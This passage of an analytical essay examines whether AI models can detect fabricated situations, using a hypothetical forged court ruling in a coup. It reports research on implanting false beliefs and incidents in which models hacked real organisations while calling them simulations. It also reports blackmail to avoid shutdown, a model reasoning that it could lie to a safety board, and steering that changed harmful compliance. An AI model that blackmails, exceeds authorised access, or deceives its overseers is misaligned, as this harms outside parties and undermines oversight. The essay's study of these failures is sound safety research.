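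There is also evidence that such beliefs don't always affect what a model does. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on invented documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses. The training changed the opinions the models gave when asked directly about these subjects, but not their behaviour on related tasks. Those documents were meant to shift attitudes, whereas an oven temperature goes straight into the program for the oven. A false court ruling is partly a fact to act on and partly an attempt to shift attitudes, so the model might accept that the court had authorised the arrests and still decline to draft the arrest orders.

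### Belief in whatever the prompt contains

A controller without access to the model's weights can only put a false claim, such as a made-up ruling, in its context. Slocum and colleagues tested this approach, using the most effective of 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact. The prompted model used the facts in its work about as readily as a model trained on them. But it often gave them up when another model argued against them, or when the researchers told it to say what it really believed.

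A coup may require only a shallow belief of this kind. The staff control everything the model reads and won't invite an opponent to argue with it, so any challenge to the ruling has to come from the model's own reasoning, which may be brief if the request looks routine.

Sutradhar and Roger wanted one model that would believe any claim its controller chose. They trained Qwen3-8B on invented documents about false facts, with the relevant fact placed in a special tag in the prompt. They then put new facts in the tag and counted a success only if the model acted on the fact and didn't mention the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the success rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

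The researchers also challenged the model twice, first by asking it to reconsider and then by telling it that authoritative references contradicted its answer. The original model held on to the false fact in 0.6% of conversations, and the trained model did so in 47%. Further training that rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag raised the trained model's rate to 55%.

The exception was facts dated after the end of the model's training. The model kept attributing these to the prompt, because its training data included nothing from that period that could make them seem like its own knowledge. A model with this general training might therefore still write "according to the ruling provided", which would be less acceptable to the researchers' judge than to the official. By contrast, when Slocum and colleagues trained a model on each fact separately, events of this kind had been the easiest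 to implant.

Sutradhar and Roger tested whether the model was only playing along by translating its activations into the words they made most likely and counting words such as "false" and "mistaken" among the top ten. The original model averaged 0.53 such words just after a false fact and 0.007 just after a true one. The trained model averaged 0.013 and 0.010, so by this measure it no longer distinguished false facts from true ones. The training method has been less successful with a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, which acted on about 90% of the facts but usually named the prompt as their source.

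Telling a model that its situation is real seems to achieve much less. The researchers placed the larger trained model in a simulated office where it could avoid a shutdown by blackmailing an executive, and it did so in 13 of 120 runs. In other runs, they added a statement that the company's mailbox was live and the situation real. The model blackmailed the executive in 8 runs with the statement in the tag, 13 with it in the system prompt and 20 with it in the user's message. The researchers saw no clear effect. The model had rarely voiced suspicion even without the statement, so there was little suspicion for the statement to remove.

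### Falsifying every check

Nate Soares argued in a 2022 essay that the real world is too large to fake. He also considered developers who try to deceive an AI by interfering with its mind. They would have to catch every test the AI made of its surroundings and falsify the result, for instance by inserting a memory of confirming that the world contained enormous computing power.

Soares thought a capable AI could make forging a scenario extremely difficult. If the AI tries to factor a large number and the developers give it a false memory of success, it may use the false factors in many plans and calculations, which will then go wrong in ways that true factors would not have caused. The developers would have to find and repair each error. The AI would also keep combining what it knows in new ways, and any combination might reveal something they had overlooked. Soares concluded that people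 who understood a mind well enough to do all this could use the same knowledge to build an AI that didn't need deceiving.

The experiments on implanted facts partly contradict him. The researchers wrote documents and ran ordinary training, without needing to understand how Llama stores its knowledge of baking, and the model inferred the consequences. When another model argued against a false fact, the trained model often cited supporting details from the story it had learned. Slocum and colleagues found that the method worked at least as well on larger models and still worked on models that had knowledge of it.

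But the same work contains a small example of what Soares had in mind. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, yet recognised it as false when the researchers asked it to find the errors in a text. The model had therefore kept some knowledge of the true law despite the training. Models that check their own beliefs more persistently than these did might find such contradictions without being prompted. Slocum and colleagues tested isolated facts and warn that larger, connected systems of belief may be harder to implant.

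Soares was also thinking of a superintelligence and of a lie about the whole world. A court ruling is connected to far fewer of a model's other beliefs than the law of gravity is, and the staff need the deception to last only until the orders are ready, so the experiments are closer to their situation than his argument is. His argument applies better to a developer who hopes to deceive a very capable AI for years, through every check it thinks of, with no chance to start again after a mistake.

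## Cases in which models took the real world for a fake

A model can also conclude that its world is fabricated when nobody is deceiving it. On 17 November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the model the date, but it did not accept it. When he showed it news articles, images and Google search results, Gemini 3 accused him of trying to trick it with AI-generated fakes and described the "dead giveaways" in his images, according to a news report carried by BusinessGhana. The images were genuine, so the model had mistaken ordinary features for signs of forgery.

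Karpathy then noticed that he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. After he turned it on, the model looked up the headlines he had given it, including one about a delay to the video game *Grand Theft Auto VI*, and found that they were true. It wrote that its "internal clock was wrong."

The tool presumably returned much the same news that Karpathy had already supplied, so the model's response changed because of the source. Giving the search more weight was fairly sensible, since a user can paste in anything but can't easily change the results of a search that Google runs.

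In February 2026, a user who read Gemini's displayed reasoning found that it treated real news as invented even when it had search results. Asked who led the US Department of War, the model named the right person, but in its reasoning it took reports dated 2026 for satire or an alternate reality. While answering another question, it concluded that the search results were almost certainly simulated and that somebody was testing how it handled made-up future events. It then planned to answer as if the results were true. Other users said they often saw the same thing.

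The final answers were nearly always reasonable, so anyone who counted false alarms from the answers alone would have missed these.

### Why real news looks invented

Gemini 3's training data ended in 2024, and the model treated 2024 as the current year. It therefore took reports of later events to be predictions, fiction or forgeries.

This starting point is wrong for every released model. Developers need months to train and test a model, and people then use it for a year or more, so almost all of that use comes after its training data end. A model that can identify 2024 as the end of its training data should assign a probability near 1 to the year being 2025 or later, even before it sees any evidence of the date. Gemini 3 should therefore have treated what Karpathy told it as likely.

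The content of the news is harder to judge. Every year is full of particular events that nobody predicted, so real headlines can look very improbable when taken together. If a model would have given each of ten real headlines a 1 in 20 chance of coming true, multiplying these gives a chance of about 1 in 10 trillion for all ten. Such a low figure is evidence of forgery only if invented news would contain more surprises than real news. It might well contain fewer, since a forger wants people to believe it.

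One reader of the February account wondered whether Gemini's suspicion was a side effect of training it to resist people who tell models strange things about their situation. This is only a guess, but it is plausible, because a model that has learned to distrust surprising claims will also distrust those that are true.

### Real systems in a test that was meant to be sealed

Gemini 3's false belief came from its own memory, but in four incidents described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the prompt was wrong as well. Anthropic was running exercises in which a model has to find information hidden on a fictional company's machines. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. In seven runs, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations.

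This happened by accident, but the official's staff could cause it deliberately by telling a model that a real request is only a training exercise. The four models misunderstood their situation in different ways.

| Model | What it took the real systems for |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Parts of a simulated internet |
| An internal research model | Parts of a sealed replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company's name |
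| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines that belonged to the exercise |

When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 at various points in the run whether the company was real, it correctly said yes in 89% of its answers. But in 75% of its answers to another question, it said that it had permission to be there. The company had almost the same name as the fictional one, and the model could reach it from the exercise network, so it assumed that the organisers had made an arrangement. Evidence that the company was real couldn't correct this mistake, and the model carried on as before when the researchers added a registration record showing that the business was years old.

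### How Claude Mythos 5 read the evidence

Soon after reaching the internet, Mythos 5 wrote of one website's defences in its reasoning: "smells like the REAL internet". One step later it concluded that the internet was probably simulated. Anthropic's earlier account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), gives two of the model's reasons. Mythos 5 did not recognise the authorities that had issued the websites' certificates, although they were genuine. It also took the systems' date, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged, much as Gemini 3 had rejected 2025 as the date.

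From then on, the model interpreted new evidence to fit this conclusion. After finding several real websites, it wrote, "This is a very elaborate simulated-internet environment." When outside systems reacted to its actions, it took them for scripted actors.

No observation could rule out a sufficiently elaborate simulation, but the model could still have estimated how likely one was. Somebody would have had to copy a large part of the internet for one exercise, whereas people often misconfigure networks.

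Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the signs of a real system by showing fresh copies of it each tool result from the run separately, without the preceding conversation. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. In its reasoning during the original run, the model had clearly identified the evidence as real only three times, in about 1% of its actions. It treated the results as part of the simulation in 72% of its actions and did not address whether they were real in the other 27%.

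The comparison is slightly unfair because the copies had to answer a question that the original model could ignore. But counting only the actions where the original model took a position raises its figure from 1% to just 1.5%.

More seriously, the copies hadn't read the assurance that there was no internet access. A model that trusts this assurance has some reason to attribute a realistic result to a realistic exercise, since such exercises often include realistic details. The results are also not independent clues, because one very good replica would explain them all. To interpret the 79%, we also need to know how often the copies call simulated results real. If that rate were 70%, a verdict of "real" would multiply the odds of reality by only about 1.1.

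The model's answers during the run are harder to excuse. Anthropic paused the recorded run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model settled on its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that possibility. The share fell to about 15% by the 250th action and to almost zero after the first *compaction*, in which software replaces a long context with a summary so that the work can continue. After the second compaction, the share rose to about 40%, then settled near 30%.

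By the time the share fell, the model had seen more evidence of the real internet than at the start. But it had also written a great deal about a "simulated" internet, so it may have based later conclusions partly on an earlier one that it had reached on poor grounds.

Another experiment suggests that recent context can outweigh older information. The researchers inserted a reminder that the model should deal only with systems named in its task. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came last in its context, but in 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it. Anthropic suspects that this "momentum effect" also contributed to the biased reading of evidence.

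The answers varied with factors unrelated to whether the situation was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real harm in 27% of its answers when the question came as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, compared with 13% otherwise. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. Asked why it was going ahead, it called that estimate a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less, although it had received no new evidence. When the researchers asked the same question in other cases where it had admitted some risk, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled down its actions 7% of the time.

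### A model that tested whether the internet was real

The internal research model was about as capable as Mythos 5 and reasoned about the question at much greater length. The machine it was working on shut down automatically halfway through the task. While searching for the machine, the model came across the public internet and spent about 50,000 tokens running tests and reasoning about whether what it had found was real.

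The results were mixed. A certificate authority's fingerprint exactly matched the genuine one, but a well-known public file store was missing, and one reply came back in 0.155 seconds, which the model considered far too fast for a real connection by that route. The model then wondered whether the systems' date of June 2026 was false and the whole exercise was running in a "future-dated, hermetically sealed replica". It decided it was in a replica and interpreted later evidence accordingly.

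These clues differ in strength. Somebody may have deleted the files, and a fast reply can come from a nearby server that has stored a copy of the page. Genuine certificates are harder to explain in a replica, since its builders could copy them but couldn't use them without the private keys.

In its reasoning, the model labelled 31% of the evidence as signs of a real system, 38% as signs of a simulation and 24% as ambiguous, and did not classify the rest. A fresh copy of the model, shown the same items one at a time, labelled 66% of them as signs of a real system.

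| Model | Evidence it called real during the run | Evidence fresh copies called real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1% | 79% |
| Internal research model | 31% | 66% |

The 31% covers only the period when the model was debating the question, which partly explains why it is much higher than Mythos 5's figure.

When Anthropic reran the debate, the model wrongly concluded in 75% of the runs that it was in a simulation, so its original mistake reflected a tendency rather than chance. Taking the majority answer from several runs would make the error more likely. If the runs were independent, at least two out of three would be wrong about 84% of the time.

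When the researchers suggested to the model that it had been biased, it agreed at least partly every time. It fully conceded the bias in 60% of its answers, and in 28% it also changed its mind and decided that the internet was real. In one answer, it said it had held evidence of reality to an impossibly high standard while accepting evidence of fakery at face value. That description is fair, but the researchers had almost supplied it themselves, since their question told the model that it had treated signs of simulation as decisive and explained away the rest. The model may have made some of these concessions just to be agreeable.

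The task gave the model a reason to prefer the answer that the internet was a replica, because the model could then keep going. If the internet was real, it had no legitimate target left and no way to finish. In another set of reruns, the researchers gave the model a command for ending a broken task without penalty. It then gave up every time within four turns of losing its target, and 40% of the time within ten turns of the debate about whether the internet was real.

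### What changed the models' minds

The researchers reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, after editing the preceding results to include clearer signs of a real system. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead with the plan about as often as before, in one case on the grounds that it was looking at either the real thing or "a very complete simulation".

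A single explicit statement worked better. When the results included a line stating that the machine was live on the public internet and not an emulation or replica, Mythos 5 never continued by the same route. In 22% of the reruns, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

That line would have been the easiest piece of the model's evidence to forge, since anyone who can simulate a website can also make it display a sentence denying that it is simulated. The model had discounted genuine certificates but believed this sentence, just as it had believed the prompt's statement about having no internet access. Mythos 5 was right to stop, because attacking a real company is far worse than abandoning an exercise. But a model that gives plain statements this much weight, like the one Donnelly and colleagues trained, is easy to convince that a real environment is fake or that a fake one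 is real.

When the researchers showed the internal research model only unambiguous evidence during its debate, it read the evidence correctly and left the real systems alone in every rerun. Each time, it then began searching for other targets that might be simulated.

Much later in the original run, the model recognised the name of a real company and stopped on its own. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. That rate rose to 100% when the model's reasoning began with a statement that the situation was real, and fell to zero when an invented name replaced the company's.

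### Signs of doubt in the activations

The models may have recognised more than they wrote. Anthropic examined Mythos 5's activations with two tools. A *natural language autoencoder* turns activations into a paragraph describing what they seem to represent. The *template lens* measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a given word.

Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly described the environment as simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real, although the nearby text did not express that idea. The template lens detected words of uncertainty, such as "perhaps", at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control text.

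The autoencoder also produced phrases such as "building a justification for continuing" for 4% of the answers in which Mythos 5 wrote that its actions were harmless and its surroundings simulated. These phrases may reveal a motive, but Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, so they may only describe the text.

Anthropic considers these results inconclusive by themselves, saying they only "weakly suggest" that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. The autoencoder's output can include invented content, and a score for a single word is hard to interpret. The 19% is also hard to judge without knowing how often the tool outputs "real" when a model is in an actual simulation. The difference between 11.6% and 8.2% is small, and a model considering whether something is simulated may well represent both possibilities.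 Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

### Anthropic's two accounts

Anthropic's account changed considerably within six weeks. On 30 July 2026, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a mismatch between the models' aims and their developers' intentions). It wrote that the models had "arguably reasonably" believed the real systems were simulations, because the prompts had said there was no internet access. It was also somewhat encouraged that the most recent model had stopped when it realised its target was real.

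On 9 September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based "solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributed the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. The reruns also suggested that the research model's decision to stop was lucky. The original account had relied on the models' written reasoning, which was itself biased. Such reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors, which flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions with access to the model's reasoning and about 50% without it.

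Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which built the models. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wide access to its transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. METR does not seem to have published its findings on these incidents yet.

### The same error without a false prompt

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) discovered a separate incident in which models taking one of its security challenges had acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, and nobody had told them they were offline. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute's researchers said at first that they didn't know how far the agent had believed it was in a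 fictional test.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined the most serious run, in which Mythos 5 called the real people it was dealing with "personas". One of its reasons was a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in a programmer's project, from which it inferred that the programmer was an AI. But human programmers who use these assistants also keep such files, so the file was not evidence either way.

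The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument that models gave about whether the programmer was real, and all 15 favoured the view that the programmer was simulated. The researchers knew the programmer was real, which may have made them quicker to notice bad arguments for the wrong answer, but it is still striking that they listed none for the right one. All the models tested used some invalid arguments, and Mythos 5 used them most often.

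Järviniemi and colleagues also added facts to the summary of earlier work from which Mythos 5 resumed its task, each suggesting or stating that the programmer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that continuing would do real harm and was outside the exercise. But it continued in every sample, even after 16 additions. This makes it doubtful that the belief in a simulation caused its behaviour, and the belief may have been mainly an excuse.

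Models can therefore make this kind of error without a false statement in the prompt. The task may still have encouraged the error, because the institute's exercise also took place on a simulated network, with the real internet beyond it.

### Why the errors favoured simulation

Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulated, so its models may have learned to assume a simulation when they are unsure. During training, that assumption would usually be right. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest on a mock website or application and justified it by saying, correctly, that the site was simulated. The same habit causes false alarms on real websites, because simulations are less common outside training.

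Anthropic didn't find a definite root cause, but it did find that Mythos 5 wasn't trained on some tasks designed to teach models to accept failure and respect limits. The company had removed these tasks partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers the removal a mistake. A version trained with more tasks of this kind averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, compared with about 4.1 for Mythos 5.

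Newer models interpret the evidence better. Claude Mythos 5.1 was shown transcripts up to the point just before the harmful steps. It acknowledged that the systems were real about 65% of the time with the Mythos 5 transcripts and about 79% of the time with the research model's. Mythos 5 did so at most 22% of the time. However, the newer model had an advantage because it was judging another model's work and had no plan of its own to defend.

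### What a few cases can show

Researchers learned of these cases because something had gone wrong. Anthropic found its first three incidents by reviewing 141,006 runs, and later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no incidents as serious beyond those three and a fourth. A false-alarm rate can't be calculated from these totals, because the question of whether the internet was real probably never came up in most of the transcripts, and a model that recognised the internet and stopped would not have caused an incident.

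UK AISI's figures are somewhat better because they all come from one challenge. The institute ran it 122 times with several models and found unsanctioned actions against real targets in ten runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those were among Mythos 5's 43 runs. That would leave one among the other models' 79 runs, so it would be a mistake to generalize from Mythos 5 to other models. The figures still don't show what the models believed, only what they did.

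Controlled reconstructions have a different weakness. Researchers can't safely give a model free access to the real internet again, so they simulate it. A model that concludes it is in a simulation is then correct, and its verdict can't count as a false alarm. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded GPT-6 Astra from their reconstruction of the incident because it suspected a simulation too often for them to trust the results. The experiments in which fresh copies judged single items avoid this problem, because the items were genuine.

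Despite these reservations, the cases show that a model can have good evidence about its situation and misread it. The models had open access to the internet, which gave them far more evidence than a single forged file would, and copies of the same models judged most of the individual items to be real.

More evidence might not have helped. If the constitutional court really had issued its ruling, a model with web access could find many traces of it. But a model that had already decided it was in a test might take each trace as a sign of how thorough the testers had been. An honest official could ask a fresh copy of the model to judge the reports one at a time, without telling it what depended on the answer. The copy would probably accept them more readily, but it might accept four well-written forgeries just as readily.

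## How suspicion changes conduct, and what developers ask of models

A model may behave well or badly whether or not it is right about being in a test. People often change their behaviour when they know somebody is observing them, which psychologists call the Hawthorne effect. Experiments show that the effect of suspecting a test depends on the model and on what it thinks is going on, although researchers often assume that suspicion makes models behave better.

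### Making a model more or less suspicious

In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) altered test awareness in three open-weight models and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. They collected passages in which each model's reasoning mentioned a possible test and others in which it only worked on the task. A linear probe on the model's activations distinguished the two kinds of passage with 93% to 95% accuracy.

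The researchers then edited the 800 rows of weights that pointed most nearly in the probe's direction. Adding a multiple of that direction to each row made the model more suspicious, and subtracting it made the model less suspicious. On a collection of harmful requests, the unedited QwQ-32B showed signs of suspecting an evaluation in 22.9% of cases. The edits raised this to 54.7% or lowered it to zero.

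To measure compliance, the researchers wrote 150 harmful tasks in two versions. One version might ask for a forged transcript from Stanford University, and the other for one from "Test University". The researchers counted the model as complying if it filled in the form that would produce the document.

| Model | Name in the request | Unedited | Made less suspicious | Made more suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
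| QwQ-32B | Real | 36% | 29% | 56% |
| | Invented | 70% | 53% | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B | Real | 20% | 42% | 22% |
| | Invented | 38% | 68% | 42% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | Real | 12% | 9% | 28% |
| | Invented | 21% | 15% | 40% |

All three models complied with forgery requests more often when the institution's name was invented. This is partly reasonable, since a transcript from Test University won't fool anyone. But greater suspicion also made the models more willing to forge documents from real institutions, though only slightly in Qwen3's case.

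Qwen3 complied with one set of harmful requests twice as often after Abdelnabi and Salem edited it to be less suspicious that it was being tested. They infer that this suspicion had made it comply less. The edit itself may also have weakened its refusals, because they allowed edits that reduced suspicion to be up to five times as strong as edits that increased it. The edits made no significant difference to compliance on two other sets of harmful requests, although partial answers made those results hard to score.

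An official who pretended the arrests were only an exercise might therefore do well with a model like QwQ but gain little with one like Qwen3.

### What the model thinks the test is for

Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a similar split within a single model. They read Gemini's full reasoning in 560 runs of three published tests. One test has 40 jobs in which the goal conflicts with ethics, such as completing a clinic's patient records before an audit when some of the data is missing. In another, the model must guess a number from unreliable hints and could cheat by opening the file with the answer. In the third, the model plays a company's AI that will be wiped within minutes unless it blackmails an executive over an affair.

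When Gemini clearly reasoned that the situation was contrived, it behaved unethically almost as often as it did overall. But it took fewer unethical actions when it suspected a trap or an ethics test, and more when it thought it was solving a puzzle or playing a part in a simulation. These suspicions could overlap, as in one run where Gemini recognised "a classic AI ethics test" but still manipulated the data and praised the "incredibly clever puzzle".

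These are correlations, and the team doesn't claim to have shown that the beliefs caused the behaviour. A model already inclined to blackmail might be more likely to describe the situation as a game.

The blackmail scenario comes from a study of "agentic misalignment" that Anthropic published in 2025. In that study, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail far more often when it wrote that the scenario was real than when it wrote that the scenario was a test. That is also a correlation, but there is some evidence that the link is causal in Claude models. Google DeepMind's team cites a system card in which Anthropic reports that a Claude Opus model showed misaligned behaviour more often when steered away from mentioning tests.

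OpenAI tracked its o3 model during training meant to improve its abilities, with no alignment exercises. The model remarked that it was being tested in 2% of alignment tests at the start and 20.6% at the end, yet in many of the tests its misconduct stayed about as common or increased. In one test, the model had to give a safety board a copy of answers it had submitted privately. It reasoned that it could lie because the board couldn't check, but then considered the risk that a "hidden evaluation" might compare the two sets.

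If a model behaves well only because it thinks somebody may be watching, the official's staff can try to remove that motive by telling it that nobody keeps a record of the session. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would also misbehave in a genuine coup if it correctly concluded that the coup was not a test.

### When detection matters

Let *p* be the probability that the court ruling is forged, *H* the cost of helping with a forged order, and *L* the cost of refusing a genuine one. Drafting the arrest orders has an expected cost of *p* × *H*, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *L*. Refusing is therefore better when:

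p > L/(L + H)

If *H* is a thousand times *L*, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. A model that put the chance of forgery at 1% should refuse without examining the file.

Whether it is worth examining depends on the stakes and the detector's accuracy. Suppose again that 10 of 1,000 rulings are forged, and that a detector flags 90% of the forgeries and 10% of the genuine rulings. The table gives the total loss over the 1,000 rulings under each of three policies, in multiples of *L*.

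| Cost of helping a forgery | Refuse if *p* is above | Always draft | Always refuse | Refuse only flagged rulings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × *L* | 9.1% | 100 | 990 | 109 |
| 100 × *L* | 0.99% | 1,000 | 990 | 199 |
| 1,000 × *L* | 0.10% | 10,000 | 990 | 1,099 |

The detector is very useful in the middle row and slightly harmful in the other two. An alarm raises the chance of forgery to 8.3%, and the absence of one lowers it to 0.11%. The model should follow the detector if the threshold lies between those figures, which happens when *H* is between 11 and 891 times *L*. If *H* is below that range, the model should draft the orders even after an alarm, and if *H* is above it, the model should refuse even when a ruling raises no alarm.

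The numbers are invented, and small changes to them can alter the conclusion. If the detector caught 92% of forgeries instead of 90%, it would be worth using in the bottom row too.

The number of forgeries is also fixed in the table. If plotters learned that a careful forgery could persuade the model, more of them would try. With ten times as many forgeries and the same 990 genuine rulings, following the detector in the middle row would result in a total loss of 1,099, more than the 990 from refusing everything. A model that always refuses gives plotters no reason to forge a ruling.

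The same formula applies to a model that suspects it is in a simulation, with *p* as the probability that its actions are real. If attacking a real company is a thousand times worse than abandoning an exercise, Claude Mythos 5 should have stopped in the Anthropic incidents even at its lower estimate of *p*, 1–2%.

### An emergency that may be real

The calculation changes if refusing would also do great harm. Suppose the court has found that the legislators are directing an armed attack planned for tonight, and the police can't detain them without written orders. *L* might then be as large as *H*, which raises the threshold to 50%. A model that estimates a 1% chance of forgery should draft the orders, and refusing may help the attackers.

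However, the model learns about the emergency from the same file. Suppose 80% of forged rulings describe an emergency like this one, compared with 2% of genuine ones. The claim should then raise the model's estimate of forgery from 1% to 29%. But if the model accepts that a genuine emergency would make *L* equal to *H*, the claim also raises the threshold from 0.1% to 50%. The model would have refused before, because 1% is above 0.1%. It now complies because 29% is below 50%, even though the ruling is much more likely to be forged.

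One reason to resist this is that *L* covers only the harm from the model's own refusal. A lawful government has other ways to get the orders written. It can show the ruling openly to civil servants, and the judges can telephone the police. Plotters can also write arrest orders by hand, but they need people they can recruit or fool. The refusal may therefore delay a real government by an hour and hinder plotters much more.

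This argument gets weaker as governments rely more on AI. If an office has dismissed everyone who used to draft such orders, a model's refusal could leave the office unable to respond to a real emergency. The model would also be a greater obstacle to a coup, so both *H* and *L* would rise, and no general formula gives their ratio.

The model could offer to draft orders that take effect only when a named judge signs them. This would be little trouble for a real court. Plotters could still forge the signature or remove the condition, but the model would not have given them a finished order.

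### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, and Claude uses its principles during training to criticise and revise its own answers. According to Fortune (2026), the constitution includes hard constraints, such as never giving meaningful help with a bioweapons attack. In a passage on political power quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Anthropic says Claude should refuse to help concentrate power "in illegitimate ways", just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Anthropic adds that this applies "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself".

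That passage covers what Claude should do when it recognises a coup. The staff forged the ruling to make the arrests look legitimate, so a model that takes the ruling as genuine could draft the orders while still following the passage.

The comparison with the soldier is more helpful. A soldier can see that the protesters are peaceful, whatever the written order says about them. Similarly, the model can see that somebody wants it to prepare the arrest of opposition legislators. The staff can invent reasons for the request, but they can't leave out the request itself, because they want the arrests.

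In its October 2026 Model Spec, OpenAI says a model should treat its actions' side effects "as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise", even if the task looks like a simulation or somebody describes it as one (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026). According to a Japanese-language article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), OpenAI's reason is that tests measure safety properly only if models behave the same way in training, tests and real use.

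The rule would have helped in cases like Mythos 5's, because it makes it much less important whether the internet is real. Mowshowitz objects that the rule mentions only side effects, and says an action's direct effects should count too. The arrests would arguably be a direct effect of the orders. The rule's exception for explicit instructions is another weakness when every input is controlled, because the official's staff can write such an instruction themselves.

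A model can treat the consequences of its actions as real without treating every document as true. It should assume that the police will arrest the people it names, but it can still doubt that the court ever ruled on them.

An earlier edition of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gave more detailed guidance on claims a model can't verify. If it is unclear where instructions came from, the model should ask the user before doing anything with serious consequences. In one example, a company's internal web page contains an instruction to switch off two-factor authentication, and the model asks the user whether this is right. That works well when the user is honest and somebody else has tampered with the page, but in the coup plot, the people who would answer the question are the ones who forged the ruling. The same edition gave tool results no authority to issue instructions by default, but a fake court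 registry can mislead the model with a false fact, without issuing any instructions.

OpenAI also told models not to enforce the law or expose wrongdoing on their own initiative. This limits the damage from false alarms. A model that mistakes a genuine ruling for a forgery delays the government a little if it declines to help, but could start a panic if it announces a coup to foreign newspapers. The 2026 edition allows models to raise concerns through proper channels where these exist, although whoever controlled a model's inputs would also decide who replied.

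On illegitimate power, OpenAI's "red lines" include a commitment that nobody should use its models for persecution or mass surveillance, and Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 edition leaves them unchanged. Under this commitment, as under Anthropic's wording, a model has to decide whether the legislators' arrests are persecution or ordinary law enforcement.

Models don't always follow such documents. In its own tests, OpenAI found that GPT-4o complied with the Spec 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87% of the time. Those figures cover everything in the Spec, including tone, so they don't measure how often a model would refuse a forged order.

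### Fixed refusals or judgement

Anthropic's constitution for Claude combines firm rules with reliance on judgement. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany notes that many parts of it offer broad principles, while others rank priorities or set hard constraints. Mowshowitz sees OpenAI's Spec as closer to a set of rules and Anthropic's constitution as more about character. But OpenAI also wants its models to use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

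A fixed refusal has an advantage against a controller, because no document or argument is supposed to change it. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec gives the example of a system message that announces a "safety testing mode" and tells the model to ignore all safety policies. The model should still refuse requests that break the highest-level rules. It should also disregard claims that thousands of people will die unless it reinterprets those rules, and if two of the rules conflict, it should do nothing. If the emergency is real, people could die because the model kept to these instructions.

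Fixed refusals work best when the conversation contains everything the rule depends on. Instructions for making a bioweapon are dangerous whoever asks for them, so the model can recognise a forbidden answer from its content. A rule against helping with *unlawful* arrests depends on facts outside the conversation, which a controller can invent. To prevent this deception, the rule would have to forbid drafting any arrest order for an elected legislator, which would also protect legislators who really had falsified an election.

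A model that uses judgement can take genuine rulings into account, but the controller has chosen the evidence it relies on. Judgement makes most sense where a mistake in either direction would be bearable and the model's checks are good enough to change its decision, as in the middle row of the table. Where the possible harm is so great that helping would be unjustified even if every available check passed, a fixed refusal loses little by skipping the checks.

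### Removing the safeguards

Anyone who controls a model's training can remove a fixed refusal or change the model's judgement. This may not take much equipment. Abdelnabi and Salem ran all their experiments on one machine with four graphics chips. They warn that others could use such edits to make models comply with harmful requests. OpenAI notes in its 2025 edition that "rail free" models, which can produce restricted content, are useful for safety testing. If a developer keeps one, a corrupt insider might be able to use it without retraining anything.

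Lawfare makes the objection in constitutional terms. A constitution normally protects people by limiting their ruler's power, and Anthropic's document is not meant to do this. Anthropic can tell Claude to refuse even Anthropic, but the company also decides whether Claude's next version will learn that instruction.

This objection is decisive when a developer's leaders and technical staff all support the coup. It has much less force when the president's staff are ordinary customers without access to the weights. An intermediate case is a developer whose leaders want the safeguards removed but need engineers to do it. Those engineers know the request is real and, like the soldiers in Anthropic's comparison, they can refuse or tell somebody.

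Outsiders may also find it easier to notice the loss of a fixed refusal than a change in judgement. If a model is never supposed to draft arrest orders for legislators, they can discover that it now does with a single request. They would need to compare its responses in many similar cases to discover that it had become more trusting of presidents. But outsiders can test only the copies they have access to, and the developer could supply the president's office with a different one.
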